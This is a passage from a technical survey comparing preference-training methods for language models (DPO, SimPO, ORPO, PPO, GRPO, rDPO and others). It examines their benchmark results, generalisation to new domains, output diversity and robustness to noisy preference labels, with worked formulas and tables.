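| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

ORPO ranks first when training starts from Mistral base and last when it starts from either instruct model. Its lead over DPO from Mistral base is 4.8 points, but this shrinks to 2.2 without IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. The survey's text says that ORPO had the highest average from both base models, but its table shows an older method, SLiC-HF, ahead of ORPO from Llama 3 base, with an average of 35.1.

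No method raised an instruct model's score by more than 0.1 points. SimPO, which did best on AlpacaEval 2, scored lower than DPO with three of the four starting models. These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training isn't mainly meant to improve, so the results don't contradict SimPO's higher win rates.

### Settings of their own, and practice in 2026

Developers of variants can fairly object that testing every method with identical settings is not neutral. Meng and colleagues found that tuning was crucial for every offline method, and they recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, at least 20 times the usual value for DPO. The difference follows from SimPO's formula. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the chosen answer reaches the required lead when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its tokens typically 1.6 times as probable.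 With β = 0.1, the gap would have to be 10, or a factor of about 22,000. No sensible model could reach that, so training would keep pushing the two answers in every pair apart without easing off.

SimPO's poor result in Li's experiments, which used β = 0.1 for every method, may therefore be due more to that setting than to its loss. But a paper that leaves DPO at 0.1 may also underrate it, because the best β for DPO in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments was half the usual default.

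HyPO, from a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, changes DPO only for pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability than the chosen one. For those pairs, it treats the reference model as neutral. In the example with 40 and 20 tokens, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 40 in log-probability, and HyPO replaces that figure with 0. This raises the loss on the pair from 0.37 to 3.24, so the model keeps learning from it. Since longer texts have lower total log-probabilities, HyPO will treat some pairs this way merely because the chosen answer is longer. Yuan and colleagues left out length normalisation because they considered it too sensitive to its settings.

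Yuan and colleagues tuned the baselines, but only over two learning rates and two values of β. The full version of HyPO also had two advantages that DPO lacked, a required margin and a stronger reference model that had already been trained with SimPO. Across the two Llama 3 models, the full version beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 8.9 points. Without the two extras it led by 4.7 points, so the new loss accounts for only about half of the improvement. The ablation doesn't include DPO with the same margin and reference model, so it doesn't show whether the new loss still helps when both methods have them.

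## Do the gains hold on new kinds of input, and what happens to diversity?

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on prompts much like the ones they trained on. Users also ask an assistant for things its developers did not anticipate, and some ask for several answers and expect them to differ. A method that wins on familiar prompts can still do badly on either kind of request.

### Three measures of generalisation

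The out-of-distribution win rate measures how well a model does on new kinds of prompt, but a high rate may only mean that the model does well on all prompts. The generalisation gap is meant to correct for this by subtracting the win rate on new prompts from the win rate on familiar ones.

Researchers can also track how the head-to-head win rate changes between familiar and new prompts. If PPO's answers beat the SFT model's on 60% of familiar prompts and 65% of new ones, PPO's advantage has grown. This comparison doesn't use reference answers, so changes in their quality can't distort it. But it is only a relative measure, so both models may have got worse on the new prompts.

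The gap is the least reliable of these measures, partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose the comparison answers are stronger on the new prompts, so that every model's odds of winning there are 0.4 times its odds on familiar prompts. In the Bradley-Terry model, every model then loses exactly the same amount of ground, but the gaps are very different:

| Win rate on familiar prompts | Win rate on new prompts | Gap |
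|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.1% | 10.9 points |
| 50% | 28.6% | 21.4 points |
| 80% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| 95% | 88.4% | 6.6 points |

None of these four models generalises better than the others, but ranking them by their gaps would put the best one first and the worst second.

### SFT, best-of-16 and PPO under a shift

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used all three measures. For summarisation, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on TL;DR and tested it on Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail news articles. They chose the learning rates using only Reddit posts, since a developer wouldn't have examples of unforeseen inputs to tune on.

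With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 scored highest on both Reddit posts and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. PPO wrote better news summaries than SFT, but all three methods scored lower on news than on Reddit posts by a similar number of points.

Best-of-16 and SFT had the same gap, which suggests that the drop came from the SFT model that wrote the 16 candidates rather than the reward model that chose among them. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. But people also agree with each other less often about the news pairs, so the reward model may have chosen about as well on news as on Reddit posts.

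A small check with human judges complicates PPO's lead on news. Kirk and colleagues had two people compare each model's summaries with the references for 25 texts from each test set.

| Judge | PPO: Reddit → news | SFT: Reddit → news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% → 24% | 40% → 8% |
| People | 48% → 30% | 40% → 30% |

GPT-4 gave PPO three times SFT's win rate on news, while people rated the two models the same. GPT-4's verdicts also imply a larger gap for SFT (32 points) than for PPO (16), while people's imply a larger gap for PPO (18) than for SFT (10). With only 25 texts, GPT-4's preference for PPO on news comes from a difference of four summaries, so the sample can't show which judge is right. Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and people as good, and it was 69% to 74% on single summaries. But the check doesn't confirm that people would see PPO's advantage on news.

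For instruction-following, the researchers used already trained models from AlpacaFarm, a public project that also supplies instructions and preference data. To test familiar kinds of input, they generated more instructions of the kind used in training. For new kinds of input, they used the AlpacaEval prompts and a set called Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt has several linked steps. One asks the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belongs there.

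PPO had the highest win rate on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. On AlpacaEval, the gaps were about equal. In head-to-head comparisons with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 each did about 3.5 points better than on the familiar prompts, but the margin of error on such a change would be about four points if both sets had 805 prompts. On Sequential Instructions, PPO's gap was much smaller than SFT's.

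Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially when the inputs differ greatly from the training data. The evidence that a larger shift favours RLHF comes mostly from Sequential Instructions. Its prompts are harder than the training prompts, but they were generated by a similar automatic procedure, so they may not be further from the training data than AlpacaEval's are. The models were also compared against answers from text-davinci-003, which the SFT model had been trained to imitate. A model trained this way will rarely beat the one it imitates, and may fall further behind on harder tasks. PPO was less limited by this because its reward came from human preferences.

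The researchers also split TL;DR itself and trained OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. SFT showed almost no gap when trained on the relationships forum and tested on other forums, or when trained on posts with a more negative tone and tested on more positive ones. Training on short posts and testing on long ones did produce a gap. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, the order was again best-of-N, PPO, SFT, this time according to a separate reward model.

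### Five preference methods on news

Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to compare SFT with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. One of the shifts was again from Reddit posts to news articles, and GPT-5 nano judged each summary against the reference.

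The table shows Llama's win rates after SFT and preference training on Reddit data alone. ORPO is left out.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO are within 1.6 points of each other on news. This doesn't support the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues draw from the gaps, that offline methods over-specialise and are brittle under a shift while GRPO is robust. DPO has a much larger gap than GRPO because it is 27 points better on Reddit posts, which isn't a weakness. PPO's gap is negative because it made the model 15 points worse than SFT on Reddit posts, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training and forgetting.

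The untrained model has a gap of 29 points even though it has learned from neither domain. This gap can only reflect how hard the two tests are for that model, and the trained models' gaps could include a similar amount.

OLMo is the clearest example of how the gap misleads, because its gap widened even though it became much better at summarising news. Before training, its win rate was 41.8% on Reddit posts and 39.1% on news, a gap of 2.6 points. After SFT on both kinds of text and DPO on Reddit preferences, its win rates rose to 87.8% and 66.9%, a gap of 20.9 points.

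The ranking of methods by gap also changed with the model. When OLMo was trained only on Reddit data, DPO's gap was about a point or less and GRPO's was 8.3 points, so the claim that offline methods are brittle rests largely on the Llama results.

### Data from the new domain against choice of method

Developers often have texts from the new domain but no preference labels for them. Karouzos and colleagues tried three ways to use such texts. Two add news articles and their reference summaries to the SFT stage, while the preference pairs still come from Reddit. In the third, pseudo-labelling, a larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three summaries of each article. Each summary becomes the chosen answer in a pair, with the original reference as the rejected answer. The student model's SFT and preference training both use these synthetic data.

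Llama's win rates on news were:

| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 36.1% | 58.1% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| SFT on Reddit and news, preferences from Reddit | 57.3% | 68.5% | 55.4% | 60.7% |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 54.9% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 63.1% |
| Pseudo-labelled news | 83.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 80.2% |

ORPO reached about 57% with either kind of news SFT and 82.4% with pseudo-labels.

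The researchers conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the preference method. The pseudo-labelling results on this test clearly support that. Every method in the table scored at least 10 points higher with pseudo-labelling than with any other strategy, and the methods ended up within five points of each other. Once the teacher's summaries were available, none of the methods in the table improved on SFT alone.

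Without the teacher, the conclusion is much weaker. Adding news to the SFT stage improved KTO by about five points at most and GRPO by about four. With SFT on both kinds of text, DPO led KTO by 13 points, so the choice of method made the larger difference there.

Some of the differences between methods may come from their settings, because each method had a single configuration and KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's. There is also no estimate of seed variance, and one result suggests it could be large. SFT on news alone gave a win rate of 54.9%, but SFT on Reddit followed by SFT on news gave only 35.2%, which is odd given that the last stage was the same. Karouzos and colleagues think that late training on news erased skills learned from Reddit, but the model that never trained on Reddit posts did better.

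### Cooking questions and harmful requests

The question-answering test used a smaller shift, from the Reddit forum AskEngineers to AskCulinary. Gaps stayed within about eight points in either direction. With Llama, pseudo-labelling raised the win rate on cooking questions from around 60% to between 72% and 76%. With OLMo, it added almost nothing to SFT, which scored 66.7% on these questions whether trained on the teacher's answers or the forum's own.

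Small gaps can also mean that the judge overlooked what had changed. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the Llama model trained with DPO on engineering questions explained how they stop fat from smoking and catching fire. The answer is useful, but a cook would probably mention gravy. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with instructions telling the judge, GPT-5 nano, to value a cook's manner and penalise engineering jargon. The engineering-trained model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the pseudo-labelled DPO model's rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they also show that a few points of measured generalisation depend on how the judge's instructions define a good answer.

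For safety, the models were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. With GRPO, Llama scored 39.5% on the violence requests when the reward model was trained on cybercrime data and 95.6% when it was trained on pseudo-labelled data on violence. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests firmly, and a refusal automatically passes the moderation test. The experiment did not measure whether the models still answered harmless questions, so a model that scored close to 100% could also be refusing many of those.

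The choice of method could matter even with pseudo-labels. After SFT on the teacher's answers, OLMo scored 95.6% on violent requests. DPO on the same data then reduced its score to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. This may be because DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which here would have included the teacher's safe answers.

### Does the judge favour the teacher's style?

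Each pseudo-labelled pair trains the student to write like the teacher and unlike the reference. The test then measures whether the judge prefers the student's summary to the reference. Training and testing therefore reward the same thing if the judge prefers the teacher's output to the reference. In a sample of the synthetic pairs, the judge, GPT-5 nano, preferred the teacher's summary to the news reference 96.5% of the time, and the teacher's output on cooking questions 97.5% of the time.

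The preference could be justified, because the CNN/DailyMail references are poor summaries. The judge and teacher also come from different companies, which rules out the most direct form of preference leakage. But models from different companies can still be biased towards the same kind of prose.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the new domain by having the teacher summarise Reddit posts too. The table gives Llama's win rates after SFT on each set of summaries.

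| Summaries used for SFT | Tested on Reddit | Tested on news |
|---|---|---|
| Posters' own Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

Training on the teacher's Reddit summaries improved news summarisation by 8 points, while training on its news summaries improved it by 47. The researchers infer that most of the benefit comes from training on the right domain. The Reddit results contradict this, because training on the teacher's news summaries was 23 points better than training on its Reddit summaries even for summarising Reddit posts.

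The two synthetic sets must therefore differ in something other than domain. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the results, because SFT on a tenth of the news summaries still gave 92.8% on Reddit and 83.7% on news. Length is an obvious possible explanation, since a summary of a long article has more to cover than a summary of a Reddit post, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. A model could learn to write fuller summaries from relatively few examples, and would then do so on both tests.

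The students picked up the teacher's stock phrasing. The DPO version opened its summaries of a food column, a Greek travel piece and a football article with "The article discusses", then reported what the author describes or advises. Exact matching found the full pattern in about 10% of pseudo-labelled summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's own, compared with about 0.2% of the human references. A judge that sees one article at a time can't detect this repetition.

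The summaries GPT-5 nano preferred may still be better. The researchers compared its judgements with people's, but only on 60 answers from each question-answering forum, where it agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time. To learn how much of the 83% reflects better summaries, people would have to compare the news summaries, preferably at similar lengths.

### DPO's implicit reward on new data

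A trained DPO model can also act as a reward model, because it implies a reward for each answer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared how often this implicit reward and a separately trained reward model ranked held-out pairs of answers correctly. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward was less accurate on other data, especially when that data came from a different distribution.

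This result matters most for iterative DPO, which needs something to label each new batch of answers. A separate reward model is the safer choice when the prompts change. The result is weaker evidence about the answers DPO models write, because better ranking did not lead to better answers in Tang and colleagues' experiments. On news summaries, Llama trained with DPO on Reddit data did as well as Llama trained with GRPO and a separate reward model.

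### How to measure diversity

Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. To measure it, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, scored the diversity of each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For across-input diversity, they took one answer to each prompt and scored all 500 together. A model that always gives the same summary of a given post, but a different summary for each post, has low per-input and high across-input diversity. Low across-input diversity means that answers to different prompts resemble each other, which is one form of mode collapse.

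Kirk and colleagues score a set of answers in three ways:

- Distinct n-grams measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the basic score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. "She fears the shop" and "She fears the crowd" contain eight words, five of them different, for a single-word score of 0.63. Longer texts repeat more words by chance, so researchers adjust the score for length.
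- Sentence embeddings measure variety of meaning. A small model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. Two summaries that say the same thing in different words should score close to 0.
- Entailment scores measure logical variety. A classifier estimates whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, the score is 1 minus the average of the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, so anything above 1 means that contradictions predominate.

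If 16 summaries of the same article contradict each other, at least some of them are wrong, so a lower entailment score may be an improvement for summarisation.

### What preference training does to diversity

PPO reduces per-input diversity in every published experiment considered here on TL;DR-trained models. The table gives the sentence-embedding scores. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports similarity, so its diversity scores here are 1 minus similarity.

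| Model | Source | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | Kirk and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2B | Sun and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 7B | Sun and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sun and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sun and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tested on news | Karouzos and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The set-ups differ in details such as the number of answers per prompt, so small differences between rows mean little. But OPT, in the older experiment, lost almost nine tenths of its diversity, while the newer models lost between about a quarter and a half. A loss as large as OPT's doesn't seem typical of PPO.

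The evidence for mode collapse across inputs is weaker. Kirk and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B's across-input diversity of wording and meaning fell slightly after PPO. In the smallest OPT model, diversity of meaning fell from 0.73 with SFT to 0.63 with PPO, but at 6.7 billion parameters both scored 0.73. Although the large OPT model trained with PPO wrote nearly identical summaries of a single post, its summaries of different posts varied in meaning as much as the SFT model's.

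Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of diversity in early tests on instruction-following. They suspected that the diversity scores, which were designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers. Sun and colleagues did find a meaningful loss on UltraFeedback, where PPO reduced Gemma 2B's embedding diversity from 0.32 to 0.23.

Diversity varies widely among the other methods. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments with Reddit data alone, diversity of meaning on news was 0.41 after KTO, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.32 after ORPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. The two online methods, GRPO and PPO, therefore ranked second and last. The researchers' claim that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity does hold for the pseudo-labelled models, where SFT and the three offline methods scored only 0.07 or 0.08, against 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

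SFT alone gave 0.07, so the collapse began when the student imitated the teacher, before any preference training. The teacher generated its summaries at temperature 0.7, which favours its most likely phrasings, so a student that copies them closely will seem repetitive even at temperature 1. PPO and GRPO recovered some variety, perhaps because the model was again trained on its own answers.

### Is there a trade-off?

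Kirk and colleagues describe a tension between generalisation and diversity, since PPO did better than SFT on new inputs but gave less varied answers. In their set-up, raising the KL penalty didn't trade quality for diversity, even though the penalty holds the model close to the more diverse SFT model. They tried penalties from 0.01 to 1.0, and larger ones made the summaries worse, as expected, but also less diverse.

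Sun and colleagues changed the reward instead. A small network predicts the model's internal state after each new token, and the model gets a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Choosing the most probable token earns no bonus, and the bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict a given kind of text. On TL;DR, this raised Gemma 2B's embedding diversity from 0.30 to 0.33, compared with 0.46 before PPO, and the reward rose slightly from 0.90 to 0.95. So some diversity can return without a loss of reward. But the reward came from the same model used in training, so the reward doesn't show that people would like the summaries as much.

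Both results rest on the assumption that diversity is good in itself. But a model that writes nonsense half the time will seem diverse. The SFT model trained on Reddit data had the highest diversity on news (0.46) but lost to the references almost two thirds of the time. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting only good answers. In the simplest version, effective semantic diversity is the number of good answers with different meanings, divided by the number of answers sampled.

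Suppose models A and B each write 16 answers. A writes four good answers, all different, while B writes 14 good answers with six different meanings among them. A's good answers are more varied because none repeats another, but B has higher effective diversity (6/16 against 4/16), and someone looking for ideas would get more of them from B.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. They counted a program as good if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and they treated two programs as having the same meaning if their outputs matched. GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories. Among good programs, those from preference-trained models were less varied, but these models wrote so many more good programs that their effective diversity was higher than that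 of the SFT and base models. Their effective diversity was also higher for stories.

The comparison uses published models, some of which differ in training data as well as method. The Llama 2 model trained with PPO, for example, is Meta's own chat model, while the SFT and DPO versions come from the Tülu project. When the outputs are programs, the pairwise version of the diversity score also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so some failures can raise the score.

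For stories, the pairwise score multiplies the quality of two answers by their dissimilarity. A rough equivalent for Karouzos and colleagues' news summaries is the square of the win rate times the embedding diversity, treating the win rate as the chance that a summary is good:

| Llama 3.1 8B on news | Win rate | Diversity of meaning | Rough effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Reddit only | 36.1% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
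| DPO, Reddit only | 58.1% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| DPO, SFT on Reddit and news | 68.5% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| GRPO, SFT on Reddit and news | 60.7% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled | 78.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GRPO, pseudo-labelled | 80.2% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The calculation is crude, and any bias of the judge towards the teacher's style inflates the last two rows. The first two columns already show that higher quality doesn't always mean lower diversity, because GRPO with pseudo-labels beats DPO in every row on both. The two pseudo-labelled models are about equally good for someone who needs a single summary of each article, but DPO's version offers little variety to someone who wants several to choose from.

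## How well do the methods cope with wrong or inconsistent preference labels?

A second careful reader would disagree with many of the labels in a preference dataset. Even on TL;DR, where OpenAI trained and screened its labellers, they agreed with each other on only 72% of pairs. Researchers have designed several variants of DPO to learn well from such data, and they often test them by adding errors to the labels.

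### The label-flip test

In the standard test, researchers flip the labels on a random share e of the preference pairs, retrain a model with each method, and plot the win rate against e. With a robust method, the win rate starts high and falls slowly as e increases.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. After the flips, the label favours A with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

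If each label is flipped with probability e, the gap between each preference rate and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the preferred answer stays the same as long as e is below 50%. Plain DPO would therefore still learn which answer people prefer if it had unlimited data, but with limited data the weaker signal is harder to distinguish from chance variation. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) estimate for a simplified model that a method that corrects for the flips needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels.

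| Labels flipped | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

People's labelling errors are not spread evenly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the weaker answer 12% of the time when the two rewards differ by 2, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2, so errors are more common when the answers are close in quality. Some labellers can also make more errors than others, because they may be careless or want something different from the rest. Other errors are shared across labellers, such as the HH crowdworkers' preference for web links that didn't work. Collecting more data reinforces these shared errors, although it averages out random ones.

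### How much win rate the noise costs

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested DPO on TL;DR and the helpfulness part of HH. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter SFT model wrote pairs of answers, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted some of the labels before training the DPO model. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the DPO model's answer above the SFT model's. They ran each experiment 5 to 10 times with different seeds.

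Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still beat the SFT model with 45% of the labels wrong, and fell below it only when the labels were completely random. This pattern fits the table, where raising noise from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of pairs needed, but raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples the number.

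The abstract's figure, a 30-point drop for 10 points of noise, therefore applies only to labels that are close to random. Labels in real datasets are probably more accurate. Gao and colleagues put the noise in these datasets at 20% to 40%, but those figures are mostly rates of disagreement between two sources of labels, and either source can be wrong. If labellers make mistakes independently, TL;DR's 72% agreement implies that about 17% of labels are wrong, not 28%.

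The researchers also varied the kind of noise. One version flipped labels at random, another made errors more likely on close calls, and a third added random error to each answer's score, as an inaccurate reward model might. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar damage. Discarding the pairs with small differences in score raised the win rate when errors clustered on close calls, even though it removed over half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which were just as common among the clear-cut pairs. The filter relied on the true scores, which a real developer wouldn't have, so its benefit is probably overstated.

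Raising β, which ties the model more closely to the reference model, did not protect DPO from noise and sometimes made the results worse.

### Two ways to correct the loss

If m is β times the margin, the DPO loss is L = −log σ(m) for a pair as labelled and L′ = −log σ(−m) with the two answers swapped.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, smooths the labels. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e:

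(1 − e) · L + e · L′

The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − e), so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − e. With e = 0.1, training moves the model towards 90% confidence in each label, whereas plain DPO would keep widening the margin. IPO also sets a finite target for the margin, but with a different loss.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

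[(1 − e) · L − e · L′] / (1 − 2e)

To see why, take a pair whose correct label would give the loss L. With probability 1 − e the label is correct and the rDPO loss is the expression above. With probability e the label is flipped, so L and L′ swap places in that expression. In the average over these two cases, the coefficients of L′ are −e(1 − e) and +e(1 − e), which cancel. The coefficients of L add up to (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L. The average rDPO loss on noisy labels therefore equals the DPO loss on clean ones.

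At e = 0.3, the division multiplies the loss by 2.5. The table shows the effect on a pair that the model ranks correctly with m = 0.5.

| Loss at e = 0.3 | Label correct | Label flipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.624 |
| cDPO | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.684 |
| rDPO | 0.099 | 1.349 | 0.474 |

Only rDPO's average matches the clean loss of 0.474. But flipping one label changes its loss by 1.25, compared with 0.5 for DPO, so its variance is 6.25 times DPO's. The factor of 2.5 is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change which model minimises the loss. It acts much like a higher learning rate, enlarging the useful signal along with the noise.

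The three methods also differ in how much weight they give a mislabelled pair relative to a correct one. DPO's updates have a weight of 0.38 if the label in this example is correct and 0.62 if it is flipped, so the wrong label counts 1.6 times as much. rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e) = 0.75 to both weights, which reduces the ratio to 1.2 and lets the correct labels, which are the majority, outweigh the wrong ones. cDPO subtracts 0.3 from both, which makes its updates smaller overall but makes the wrong label count about four times as much as the right one.

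rDPO has a weakness that the average hides. Its weight never falls below 0.75 at this value of e, so it keeps pushing on a pair however well the model already ranks it. That does little harm if similar pairs with opposite labels push back. Most preference datasets give each pair only one label, though, and a large model may be able to memorise the wrong ones.

### Flipped labels and real ones

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They generated reviews with GPT-2 Large, kept 10,000 training pairs whose sentiment differed by more than a set threshold, and flipped 40% of the labels. The maximum reward is 1.

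| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | – | 0.83 |
| IPO | – | 0.82 |
| rDPO | – | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| PPO, reward model trained with smoothed labels | – | 0.87 |
| PPO, reward model trained with the rDPO correction | – | 0.94 |

rDPO recovered everything that DPO had lost, while cDPO did worse than plain DPO. The relative weights could explain cDPO's result, but the same smoothing helped when the researchers applied it to PPO's reward model, so they can't be the whole explanation.

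The table also gives some evidence against the claim in Xiao and colleagues' survey that a separate reward model smooths out label errors. The flipped labels reduced reward by 0.21 for PPO, which uses a separate reward model, but by only 0.11 for DPO. This comparison covers one small task, and PPO made only one pass through the data.

Early stopping, a simpler remedy, might have recovered some of the reward DPO lost. DPO's reward was 0.93 after 200 of its 1,000 training steps, fell to 0.72 at step 400, and then settled at 0.88. Stopping at step 200 would have closed almost half the gap between 0.88 and 0.99. A noise-aware method should have to beat a DPO baseline stopped at its best point on held-out data.

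This test also suits rDPO unusually well, because every error was a random flip at a rate the experimenters had chosen. For HH, Chowdhury and colleagues added no flips and had to guess e. They tried four values with rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used it for cDPO too. With Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against the chosen replies improved on the SFT model's by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The methods ranked in the same order in the film-review test, but the HH comparison favours rDPO because e was tuned only for that method.

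An independent test on other data gives rDPO less support. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two instruct models on UltraFeedback prompts without adding any label flips. With Mistral 7B, rDPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.1%, about the same as DPO's 28.5%. With Llama 3 8B, rDPO's rate was 37.3% and DPO's was 40.8%. The gap in raw win rate was larger, with rDPO at 35.4% and DPO at 42.9%.

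This may be because the labels came from a reward model, which picked the best and worst of five answers for these datasets from the SimPO paper. A reward model's mistakes are mostly systematic biases, such as favouring a certain format, and subtracting a share of the swapped loss doesn't correct them. Even a few biased labels can matter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, less than 1% of the pairs gave a reward model a strong bias towards lists. Robustness to random flips is therefore poor evidence of robustness to the errors in real preference data.

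### Deciding which pairs to trust

Methods that use a single value of e treat an obvious preference and a near tie as equally doubtful. Several newer methods instead adjust the influence of each pair.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), draws on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on a range of datasets close to the one collected. In place of the average loss over a batch, Dr. DPO minimises

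−β′ · log( average of exp(−L/β′) )

A pair with a high loss contributes little to this average, so the model learns less from labels to which it assigns low probability. For the earlier pair with m = 0.5 and β′ = 1, the extra factor is 0.62 if the label is correct and 0.38 if it is flipped. These are DPO's own weights in reverse, so the correct and flipped labels have equal influence. Raising β′ brings the method closer to ordinary DPO. The danger is that when the model is wrong, the method also gives less weight to the labels that could correct it.

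One experiment in the same paper tested the effect of bad answers rather than bad labels. The researchers added text from an untuned GPT-2 Large to the SFT data for film reviews and left the preference pairs unchanged. The model with cleaner SFT data reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence, but the difference disappeared once the divergence exceeded 10.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, focus on answers that appear rarely in the data. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the worse one wins a comparison about 27% of the time, so an answer that appears only once can look better or worse than it is. They construct a problem with three possible answers in which DPO, IPO and SimPO can all fail in this way, however large the dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained model's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable in at least about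 10% of possible datasets.

POWER-DL replaces the KL penalty with a weighted measure of how spread out the model's choices are, and shifts the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the model. Across four training set-ups, it beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.1 to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. The experiments used ordinary preference data, where nobody knows which labels were due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from handling those labels better.

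RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' own method, estimates the probability that each label is correct. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the labelled order, and η the labeller's estimated reliability. Bayes' rule gives

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

RE-PO then trains on the labelled order with weight w and on the reverse order with weight 1 − w, and moves η towards the average w of that labeller's pairs. For DPO, this amounts to cDPO with a separate e for every pair. Suppose the model gives the labelled order a 20% chance. If the labeller is 90% reliable, w is 69%, and the update pulls the model from 20% towards 69%. If the labeller is 60% reliable, w is 27%, and the update pulls the model only towards 27%.

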